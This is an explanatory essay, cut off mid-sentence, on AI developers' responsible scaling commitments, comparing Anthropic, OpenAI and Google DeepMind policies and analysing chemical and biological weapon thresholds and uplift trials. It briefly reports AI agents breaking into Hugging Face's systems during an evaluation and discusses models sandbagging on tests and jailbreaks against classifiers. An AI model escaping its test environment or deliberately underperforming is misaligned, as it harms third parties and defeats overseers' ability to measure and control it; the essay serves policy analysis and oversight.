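# Responsible scaling commitments: what AI developers pledge about models with dangerous capabilities

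## What a responsible scaling commitment is and what it must contain

A responsible scaling commitment is an AI developer's published promise that, if one of its future models shows a stated dangerous capability, the company will delay releasing the model or training it further until stated protections are in place. "Scaling" means making models more capable by training them with more computing power and data. Anthropic publishes its commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind in its Frontier Safety Framework. Researchers often call these documents frontier safety policies, where "frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day.

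Responsible scaling commitments address harm on a very large scale. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the threshold at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning rather than any statutory sense. Other company rules cover lesser harms. The commitments began as voluntary, and GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describes them as a foundation for later regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

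### The form of the promise

In a responsible scaling commitment, a developer pledges that if its model has a particular capability, it will not take a step it would otherwise take until a set of protections is in place. This form is appealing because a developer and its critics can agree on what should happen if a dangerous capability arrives without agreeing on when or whether it will.

An if-then statement can still commit its maker to very little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The condition is a belief inside the company, which no outsider can observe, and the sentence does not specify what evidence would change that belief or what would let work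 resume. Amodei did not offer the remark as a formal commitment, but it shows how much a drafter must specify beyond the "if" and the "then".

The Y in the formula can be either of two steps. Under a release pledge, the company withholds the model from outsiders until the protections are in place. Under a development pledge, it also stops training the model. OpenAI separates the two by level of danger. It will not release a model at its "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and at its "Critical" level it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) combines both pledges, opening with a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. The company dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February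 2026.

The two pledges guard against different dangers. Holding back a release keeps customers from misusing the model, but it doesn't stop a thief from copying the model from the company's servers, an employee from abusing it, or the model itself from doing damage while the company is still testing it. The last of these happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) draws the lesson that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone, which means running a model in an isolated computing environment. OpenAI now divides a model's life into three stages (research, use by its own staff, release to others) and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. Use by staff is easy to forget when drafting a commitment, but a company that keeps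 a model from every customer can still set it to work on the company's own code, with access to the company's systems.

Development pledges burden a company more than release pledges do, and they are harder for outsiders to check. Releases are public, but a company that quietly continued a training run would leave few traces that outsiders could find.

### The basic terms

A developer begins with a threat model, an account of who could use the AI model to cause which harm, and by what steps. The developer uses it to identify which abilities matter and to set a capability threshold, the described level of ability at which the promised response is due. OpenAI's framework has two threshold levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2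 thresholds cover help with known and novel chemical or biological weapons, respectively.

Many thresholds depend on uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with other available tools. If a textbook and a search engine would work as well, the model provides no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming. The comparison needs a fixed baseline because the other tools now include other AI models. OpenAI's High threshold for biological capability therefore uses the tools available in 2021.

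Testing a model for such abilities requires elicitation, which means getting it to show the most it can do. Testers often use a helpful-only model, a test version that almost never refuses for safety reasons, because a refusal would hide the ability they are looking for. They also have to account for sandbagging, when a model deliberately underperforms in a test. OpenAI responds to sandbagging either by finding an elicitation method that overcomes it or by assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model could have scored.

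After the tests, the developer makes a determination, which is a formal decision about whether the model has reached a threshold. If the tests are inconclusive and the developer cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold, it may make a precautionary designation and treat the model as though it has.

Safeguards are the measures that keep a capability from causing harm. They include the model's own refusals, limits on access, monitoring of use, and protection of the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. They also include classifiers, which are separate models that screen inputs, outputs or internal activity for prohibited content. Red-teaming is an organised attempt by testers to make a model or its safeguards fail. Red-teamers look for weaknesses such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse.

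### Origins and spread, 2023 to 2025

The idea came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and was called ARC Evals in 2023. Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. It defined levels of capability and required a set of protections for each, which the company called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The company still uses "ASL-3" for its current protections, but it no longer defines future levels that way.

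OpenAI followed with the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At the AI Seoul Summit that same month, a meeting of governments and companies, sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish protocols for evaluating and reducing severe risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Four more companies have signed since.

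By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published a frontier AI safety policy: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares them on nine points. All twelve describe safeguards for release, some form of accountability, and a way of updating the policy. Eleven cover protecting the model's weights. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine give a timetable for testing. Only seven commit to eliciting a model's full capability when they test it. Without that commitment, a company can run every test on time and still underestimate what the model can do.

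METR found conditions for halting release in nine policies and conditions for halting development in eight. By its lists, six companies had both (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft). Naver, Amazon and xAI had conditions only for halting release, Magic and NVIDIA only for halting development, and Cohere had neither. A company can therefore have a frontier safety policy without promising to halt either. METR's count is a year old and uses a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since rewritten.

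### The parts of a commitment

The if-then sentence leaves open most of what people would later argue about, so a full commitment must also specify which models it covers, where the threshold lies, when testing happens, exactly what the company will do, who decides, what exceptions apply and how the text can be changed.

A responsible scaling commitment must specify which models it covers, including those that only staff use. Anthropic's policy commits it to regular Risk Reports, public documents that set out the dangers of its models and the case for continuing. Each report covers all publicly available models and any model that Anthropic deploys internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Reports cover other internal models only if Anthropic determines that they could pose risks from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) or from automated research,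 and that these risks significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. Coverage of these other models therefore depends on Anthropic's own view of what "significantly" means.

A threshold can be a test score or a description. Scores are easy to check, and METR notes that xAI and Magic rely on them heavily. But a score can stop reflecting the danger it stands for, for example when models learn to do well on a test whose tasks have little to do with real harm. Most developers prefer descriptions, which stay closer to the danger but require someone to judge whether a model fits them.

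Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it can be to describe a capability precisely. In February 2026 the company defined the threshold as AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI improves or only the productivity of researchers, and in April the company specified the rate of improvement. Doubling researchers' output would not necessarily double that rate. Suppose that in a normal year computing power and algorithms each improve threefold, so that the effective scale of training grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81 times, so progress has doubled only if a single year brings roughly an 81-fold increase. In July Anthropic revised the threshold again and conceded in its changelog that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

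In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic declared that the threshold for doubled progress had been met, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), a newsletter article that quotes the company's stock-market filing. Anthropic based the decision on the models it expected to build, while the system card for its newest model, dated one day earlier, put that model below the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic act on what it will "observe or expect". A drafter should decide deliberately whether a forecast can trigger the promise, because this determines whether the company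 must act before the dangerous model exists or only once it does.

Testing schedules can follow the calendar, the growth of the model, or events such as a release. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months. The October 2024 version required them after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model. The current version sets no such trigger for testing but requires a Risk Report every three to six months. It also requires a separate analysis when the company publicly releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of the relevant kinds.

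The oldest of these rules produced one of the few clear findings on record about whether a developer kept its commitment. Reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month limit. It could report this because the policy specified a number of months, although it called the definition of the interval ambiguous. Anthropic also disclosed in the review that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. This lapse is arguably more serious, since a weak test can miss a capability altogether, but checking the deadline would not have revealed it. Anthropic said the extra days went into better elicitation, and it lengthened the interval to six months. A schedule that is too tight does push testers towards quick,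 shallow work. Drafters can address this by setting both a deadline and a minimum standard for the tests.

The exact wording of the promised response determines when a company may resume development. For a Critical model, the table of thresholds in OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to further development "until we have specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this lets the company resume once it has specified the safeguards and controls, even if it has not built them. Elsewhere, the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, which is a stronger condition. Someone judging OpenAI's conduct would have to choose between the two.

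Anthropic's current text makes it hard to tell commitments from recommendations and goals. It sets the company's own plans beside "ambitious industry-wide recommendations", which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone, so readers can easily mistake a recommendation for a pledge. The company does commit to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Many of its other plans are in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated public goals that it describes as "not hard commitments".

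Anthropic and OpenAI both leave the final decision to management. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that helps choose the directors. The officer also decides how to interpret the policy. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the result. Such arrangements are not unusual for a company, but they give the decision to people who also answer for its commercial success. A commitment can offset some of that by requiring them to write down their reasons and publish any decision to overrule their advisers.

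Exceptions are often written into a commitment's conditions. Anthropic's policy now firmly commits the company to delaying development in two competitive situations, roughly when it has a clear lead or when all its close rivals have strong protections of their own. In other situations, the company says it would strongly consider pausing. The policy also allows the company to argue from marginal risk, that is, to argue that its own models add relatively little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. METR's comparison has no heading for exceptions, so a policy can score well on its list and still contain them.

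Every policy allows for amendments, which is sensible because the models change so fast. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them in 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose each change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new text "prior to or on its effective date", with a record of what changed. This makes changes visible, but a change can still take effect on the day the public learns of it.

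OpenAI's framework is older and its position less settled. Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company planned to rewrite it. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI applied the existing framework's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. In November it described new working rules, including safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by December 2026, so the company should still be judged against the April 2025 version, although its practice has changed since then.

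The table compares the three companies. Its Google DeepMind entries are based on METR's comparison, which for several elements records only that a policy contains them.

| Part | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.0, as METR recorded it in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All public models; internal models that the company judges significantly riskier than earlier ones | "Covered systems", in development and at release | Frontier models and systems |
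| Threshold | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | High and Critical levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment |
| Testing schedule | Risk Report every 3–6 months, plus analyses of single models in stated cases | Before release and during development | Present |
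| Response: release | Maintain or improve stated protections; delay in two competitive situations | No release at High until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | Halting condition present |
| Response: further training | Delay in the same two situations | Halt at Critical until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Halting condition present |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, on advice from the Safety Advisory Group; a board committee oversees | Accountability element present |
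| Exceptions | Marginal-risk argument, with approval by board and trust | Clause on marginal risk | No heading in METR's comparison |
| Right to amend | Board approves after consulting the trust; public changelog | Periodic updates; changelog | Present |

### Rewriting a vague pledge

Consider an invented pledge of a familiar kind:

> We will not deploy models with dangerous capabilities until appropriate safeguards are in place.

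Nobody could ever show that a company had broken it. The company decides what counts as deployment, which capabilities are dangerous and which safeguards are appropriate, and it can decide all three after the event. The replacement clauses below use invented figures and an imaginary annex of tests. They take biological harm as the example and leave the content of the tests aside. Coverage and the threshold come first:

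> This commitment covers every model of ours that outscores our last tested model on any of the three general tests in the annex, and every later version of such a model. "Deploy" means giving access to anyone outside the company, paid or unpaid. A model reaches the threshold if people with basic scientific training, working on the harmless stand-in tasks in the annex, succeed at least twice as often with the model as with the internet alone. We also treat a model as having reached the threshold if we have not finished this study or cannot rule out that result.

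The first clause replaces "significantly more capable" with a comparison that anyone with the scores can repeat. The last sentence puts the burden of proof on the developer. Without it, a developer could avoid the threshold by never finishing the study, or treat an inconclusive result as permission to proceed.

> We complete the study before we deploy a model. While training continues, we complete a new study within 90 days of completing the last one. Each study uses a helpful-only version of the model and the elicitation methods in the annex. We publish each study's completion date within 14 days.

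This wording measures the interval from the completion of one test to the completion of the next, which removes the kind of ambiguity Anthropic found in its own early rule. It also covers the quality of the test, so a company cannot meet the deadline with a weak test.

> Once a model reaches the threshold, nobody outside the company receives access, staff use the model only to test its safeguards, and within seven days we stop all training that builds on it. We may deploy the model after an outside team from the annex has spent 400 hours attacking the safeguards without obtaining a full answer to any of its test questions, and we have published the team's report. We may resume training after an outside auditor has confirmed in writing that the security controls in the annex are working.

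The clause now has separate instructions for release, staff use and training. Each suspension lasts until someone outside the company has signed a document ending it. The clause no longer uses the word "appropriate", and a company can no longer satisfy it by specifying a safeguard it doesn't yet have.

Anthropic's Roadmap includes a target of this kind. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match the combined efforts of the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people who report such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the automated system equalled or beat the best human entry in all 24 pairings of eight questions with three generations of classifiers. The company assessed its own results, but it had set the standard and the date beforehand, and a reader can see what would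 have counted as failure.

A checkable promise can still require very little. In another goal on the same page, Anthropic committed to completing an internal report on how long it keeps customer data and, within six weeks, either publishing a new goal or announcing that it would not. It finished the report on 29 March and announced on 5 May that it would not set a new goal. Anthropic kept its promise, but the public learned little about whether its data practices had become safer.

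> The chief safety officer decides in writing, within 14 days of each study, whether the model has reached the threshold. If the chief executive overrules that decision, we publish that fact and the reasons within seven days. The only exception to this commitment is access for government testers and the outside teams listed in the annex, and we publish each use of the exception within seven days. We may change this text after 60 days' public notice, with reasons, and earlier versions stay online. No change weakens our obligations for a model that has already reached the threshold.

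A notice period prevents a developer from postponing a deadline just before it falls due. On 5 May 2026, Anthropic moved the deadline for one of its security projects from 15 May to 30 September, explaining that it had reassigned the staff to something more urgent. That may well have been the right decision, but under a rule requiring 60 days' notice, the May deadline would have stood and the company would have had to report that it missed the goal and explain why.

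Anthropic's history is the best argument against making commitments too precise. Its 2023 policy required it to spend 1% of computing power on elicitation and to keep a sixfold safety margin between tests and thresholds. Anthropic dropped both figures a year later, arguing that specific methods go out of date and that the science could not yet support a confident margin. "Twice as often" and "400 hours" could prove just as arbitrary. But a company whose precise figure turns out to be wrong has to change it in public and give a reason, whereas one that promised "appropriate safeguards" can lower its standard without changing the text.

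With the new clauses, an outsider who has the published dates and reports can tell whether a release came before the attack team had finished, whether a study was late and whether the company invoked an exception. The outsider still can't tell whether the company trained a model without ever putting it through the tests, or kept training after the seven days had passed. Someone outside the company's chain of command would need to see its list of training runs to detect either.

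## Setting a threshold for chemical and biological weapons

A threshold for chemical and biological weapons must specify who the model would help, what kind of weapon they want, how much help counts, and what the developer compares that help with. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the lower threshold covers helping people with basic scientific training make a known weapon, and the upper threshold covers helping more highly trained people make a new weapon. Many people have a science degree, so even a small increase in each person's chance of success would matter. Far fewer people could use help at the upper level, but a new weapon could do more damage, and society would have fewer defences against it.

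The table compares the levels in OpenAI's framework with those in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Level | Who receives help | Weapon | How much help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Known | Meaningful help that enables them to create it | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model can run the equipment itself | Highly dangerous and new; for a self-running model, also regulated ones | Enables the expert to develop it, or completes the whole production cycle | Not stated |
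| Anthropic, CB-1 | People or groups with basic technical training | Known, with serious potential for catastrophe | Significant help to make or obtain it, and to deploy it | Not stated |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | New, with effects at least comparable to COVID-19 | Replaces scarce expertise across the whole project | The best AI models of 2023 |

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets a single level. A model reaches it if, in the company's reference scenarios, it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm is closer to what people worry about than a description of the model's abilities, but it depends on how many people would try and how often they would succeed, and both are very hard to estimate. The level covers known and new weapons, but not help to well-resourced teams.

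### What the levels cover and leave out

OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1 threshold are similar but cover different steps. High covers helping a novice create a weapon, while CB-1 covers helping someone make or obtain one and also deploy it. A model that could guide novices through production but not help with deployment would therefore reach High but might stay below CB-1. CB-1 also covers help with obtaining a weapon that someone else has made, which OpenAI's wording leaves out.

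OpenAI also puts chemical and biological weapons in one category and uses biological tests as indicators for both, because biological weapons could do more harm. But biological tests alone can understate how much a model helps with chemical weapons. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, reports that expert testers rated the model's help with chemical weapons above the median rating for biological ones.

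Both companies' thresholds leave a gap when a model helps trained people make a known weapon. A professional microbiologist is not a novice, so High and CB-1 don't apply. CB-2 doesn't apply because the weapon isn't new, and Critical applies only if the model can complete the whole production cycle without human intervention. A model that helps a microbiologist will often help novices too, and so reach the lower level anyway, but some models may be useful mainly to people who know enough to question their answers. Anthropic's policy used to come closer to covering this case. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons, and its summary of the change did not limit this to new weapons.

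The amount of help is the vaguest part of every level, since "meaningful" and "significantly" are not quantified. CB-2 is the most specific level. In footnotes, Anthropic describes the team as having, for example, millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programmes. It describes the scarce experts as belonging to a small group of world-leading specialists, "e.g., hundreds".

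### Choosing the baseline

The same model can appear harmless or dangerous depending on the baseline. Suppose each new model makes novices 20% more likely to succeed than the previous one. A developer that compares each model with its predecessor will find a factor of 1.2 every time and may never call the help meaningful. After ten models, the total increase is a factor of about 6.2 (1.2^10), which a developer that always compares with 2021 would see.

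Fixed baselines become harder to test against over time, because nobody can give a control group the internet of 2021. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a 2025 laboratory trial in which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues had to block chatbots and AI search summaries on the control group's devices and network. Four of the 76 people in that group still reported occasional use of AI tools. The group also had the websites and videos of 2025, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. If online teaching material has improved since 2021, a trial like this understates uplift as OpenAI defines it.

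Another drawback of a fixed baseline is that once most models on the market exceed it, every new release does too, and the result no longer distinguishes a slightly better model from a much more dangerous one. To address this, drafters can use the fixed baseline to decide whether safeguards are required and separately publish a comparison with the best models already available. If a company compares its models only with the best available ones, a series of small increases in capability may never trigger its commitment to add safeguards.

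### Kinds of evidence

Developers can't test a weapons threshold by letting people build weapons, so they always rely on substitute tests. The easiest to run is a test of knowledge. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored 56% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images, against an average of 22.1% for human experts. Scores like these show that a model can answer questions written by specialists, but not that a novice could build a weapon with its help, because the novice would still have to work out what to ask, notice wrong answers and carry out the work by hand.

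Longer automated tasks require the model to plan a whole process. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable on two such tasks, and Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and 0.91. Its predecessor, Mythos Preview, had scored slightly higher on the first, at 0.81. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers and often skipped small steps that earned points, and concluded that the model's relevant abilities had not declined. If the company had used 0.80 on that task as its threshold, the more capable model would have fallen below it because its answers were shorter.

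Other tests use unpublished data, so that a model cannot have memorised the answers. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, asked Mythos 5 to predict how genetic sequences would perform and to design better ones. The company had set the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market in the field, and the model matched the best of them. Anthropic calls this kind of skill necessary but insufficient for designing something dangerous, and the task does cover only one of many steps.

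Expert testers can judge a whole plan, including its errors, so their assessments come closer to measuring the actual threat. But no grader can carry out the plan to test it, so these assessments remain opinions. In Anthropic's tests, the experts who had guided the model in producing catastrophic scenarios also graded the scenarios' feasibility, and they judged most of them feasible. Graders who had not helped produce the scenarios would be better placed to be sceptical.

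An uplift trial directly estimates how much a model helps with a task by comparing people who use it with people who don't. Paper-based trials test planning, while laboratory trials also test whether people can do the work. Even laboratory trials are far from a real attack, because they use harmless stand-ins and leave out intent, secrecy and deployment.

Records of misuse, by contrast, cover actual attempts but have no control group. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes seven kinds of activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. The company chose its most notable and novel cases, so the report does not show how common such attempts are. Only one case involved Mythos-class models, and it was illicit distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs).

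### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the largest public randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work of this kind. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people, most of them undergraduates with little laboratory experience, worked alone on five tasks. Together the tasks were a harmless stand-in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers. Participants received goals but no instructions on how to reach them, and the staff who graded their samples did not know which group had produced them.

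The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, and its 95% confidence interval, 0.24 to 2.62, is compatible with anything from a large hindrance to a large benefit.

Other measures favoured the models somewhat. In the cell culture task, which tests whether someone can keep cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group (p = 0.059), and they succeeded about six days earlier. A larger share of the group with models also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models make success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely (95% interval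 0.74 to 2.62).

The estimate of 1.4 relies on the assumption that effects are similar across tasks. For the three core tasks together, the pooled model gives a ratio of 1.32, even though the group with language models completed them slightly less often. Pooling is a reasonable way to use scarce data, but the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, and the interval includes the possibility of no effect. I would treat 1.4 as a rough guess at the average effect of mid-2025 models.

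A trial of this size can reliably detect only a large effect on the main measure. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, a study has an 80% chance of finding a real difference if that difference is about 2.49 standard errors (1.645 for significance plus 0.842 for the 80% chance). If 6.6% of the control group succeed, the rate with language models has to be about 20%:

- Difference: 20.0 − 6.6 = 13.4 percentage points
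- Standard error: √(0.066 × 0.934 ÷ 76 + 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 77) ≈ 5.4 percentage points
- Ratio: 13.4 ÷ 5.4 ≈ 2.5

The models would therefore have had to triple the success rate. The exact test that Hong and colleagues used is stricter than this approximation, so the true figure is probably a little higher. They calculated a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but the tasks proved much harder than expected.

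By the same formula, detecting a true doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 250 people in each group. A company that has promised to act once novices succeed twice as often with its model could run a trial with 153 people, find no significant effect and release the model, even though such a trial would miss a real doubling more often than not. If the company also promised to act when it cannot rule out a doubling, the same trial would put the mid-2025 models over the threshold, because the interval includes a ratio of two. This wording also gives the company a reason to pay for a larger study.

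The models' weak effect has at least two plausible explanations. Novices may not recognise bad advice. In the cloning task, which involves assembling pieces of DNA, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Participants with models asked for their first materials sooner than the others, but they asked for the correct ones at about the same rate. They may also have used the models poorly, since 40% never uploaded an image. However, people who used the models more did no better in the cell culture task, so more practice might not have changed much.

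The trial was easier than a real attempt in that participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to acquire materials or combine the separate tasks into a single project. It was harder in that they had only eight weeks and could not study outside their sessions or ask anyone for help. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but the researchers registered their main measure in advance and did not know who was in which group.

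### Uplift tests with 2026 models

No one appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 are more recent but much smaller, and participants produced plans rather than physical results. They generally worked with a helpful-only version of the model.

In the chemical trial, seven chemists with PhDs used the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" over the internet-only group but doesn't give the size of the effect, and three people are too few for a precise estimate. The participants also found arithmetic errors, and noticed that the model presented invented quantities as confidently as ones it had looked up.

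In the biological trial, five teams each combined a biologist with a PhD, an expert in operations and an experienced user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but graders found critical gaps in every plan when they stress-tested it. All five teams used the model, so the trial can't show whether teams without it would have done worse, or whether a leading specialist's plan would have had such gaps too.

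In the third exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to write a strategy for protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three pairs with a general microbiologist outperformed all three pairs with a specialist on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools.

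With only six pairs, the ranking could easily be luck. If all six were equally good, two general pairs would take the top two places one time in five. But Anthropic was asking whether generalists could keep up with specialists, which is easier than beating them. The result counts in favour of the model on that question, although it concerns one defensive problem in plant biology.

### Mythos 5 and the CB-2 threshold

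Anthropic released the model in two forms in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had classifiers that block high-risk work in biology and other fields. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and went to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1, though it acknowledged that it is hard to be fully confident. It cited the model's specific, actionable information, which could save even experts substantial time. The decision changed little because the company already had ASL-3 protections.

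The decision on CB-2 was harder. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached the threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and that it could probably help expert teams develop new biological weapons faster and materially increase their chances of success.

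Anthropic gave two main reasons. The model was weak at open-ended invention, recombining published knowledge well but rarely proposing anything reviewers considered new. It also had poor strategic judgement, sometimes carrying out plans after detecting flaws in them and missing how errors build up over a long project. The company added that AI systems tend to do worse in real work than in tests, and that getting the best science out of a model still takes expertise in both science and language models. Anthropic also could not test in a laboratory whether the model's designs would work.

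A model meets CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. With the model, a well-resourced team must be able to complete the whole project, from design to deployment, without recruiting the leading specialist it would otherwise need. The requirement to complete the whole project favours Anthropic's judgement. A model that rarely has new ideas and recovers badly from mistakes seems a poor replacement for a leading researcher. The critical gaps in all five biological plans also support that judgement, even without a control group.

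Other parts of the reasoning fit the threshold's wording less well. Anthropic says the model does not replace "most forms" of world-class expertise, and that replacement may now be possible in a few areas. But the threshold concerns whichever expertise is the main barrier. If that expertise falls in one of the few areas, the model could meet this part of the definition even if it could not replace experts in any other field. Anthropic has good reason not to identify these areas publicly, but because it doesn't, outsiders cannot check the most important step in the reasoning, which is whether the areas include the main barrier.

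The argument that the model needs skilled users is also weaker for CB-2 than for CB-1. By Anthropic's definition, a CB-2 team has millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs, so it could hire people who know how to use the model. Anthropic expects that better prompting and software would fix some of the faults its testers found, including invented citations and dropped constraints in long sessions.

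The crop exercise is also stronger evidence for substitution than it first appears. A direct test of CB-2 would compare generalists using the model with specialists using tools from 2023, but in the exercise the specialists had the model too. Assuming that it helped them, or at least did not hold them back, the generalists were compared with a stronger group than the threshold requires. This does not overturn Anthropic's conclusion, since the exercise involved few teams and no weapon, but it makes the judgement closer than it looks from the list of weaknesses alone.

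Anthropic had changed the threshold on 26 May, two weeks before it published these findings. The equivalent level in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) covered models able to "significantly help threat actors" such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 in June closely matches that wording. In *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the new threshold was strictly harder to meet, because the only help it counted was replacing elite specialists. He also objected that Anthropic called the change a clarification in its Claude Opus 4.8 system card but a revision in its policy. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, makes the same objection.

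Calling the new threshold "strictly harder" to reach slightly overstates the change. The old text required weapons that could do damage "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19, whereas the new text includes weapons comparable to COVID-19. A model that could replace a specialist in making a weapon on that scale would reach the new threshold but not necessarily the old one. For Mythos 5, however, the deciding issue was the amount of help, and the new wording requires much more of it. Under the old wording, Anthropic would have had to concede that the model met that part of the definition. It could still have argued that the weapons in question would not do enough damage, but in June it did not need to.

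The determination had less effect on the release than one might expect. At CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. Even without a CB-2 finding, it gave Fable 5 new classifiers for frontier biology research and set up a programme to let vetted users use those abilities. But at CB-2 the company also recommends that the whole industry adopt security strong enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal the model. Anthropic acknowledged that a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards. If Anthropic had found that the model had reached CB-2, it would have fallen short of its own recommendation, though not of a binding promise.

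In September Anthropic judged that the next version, Mythos 5.1, also had CB-1 abilities but remained below CB-2, again "with some uncertainty". It kept the same biological safeguards.

On balance, Anthropic's judgement is defensible under the wording of May 2026, but the wording leaves out a danger that the company itself reported. A model can make expert teams faster and more likely to succeed without replacing any of the experts. Anthropic recognises the difference in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, where it calls the help to people who lack the ability to make such weapons limited, but says it is uncertain how far the model might speed up those who already have expertise. A drafter who wants to cover both could write a threshold with two conditions (the figures are again invented):

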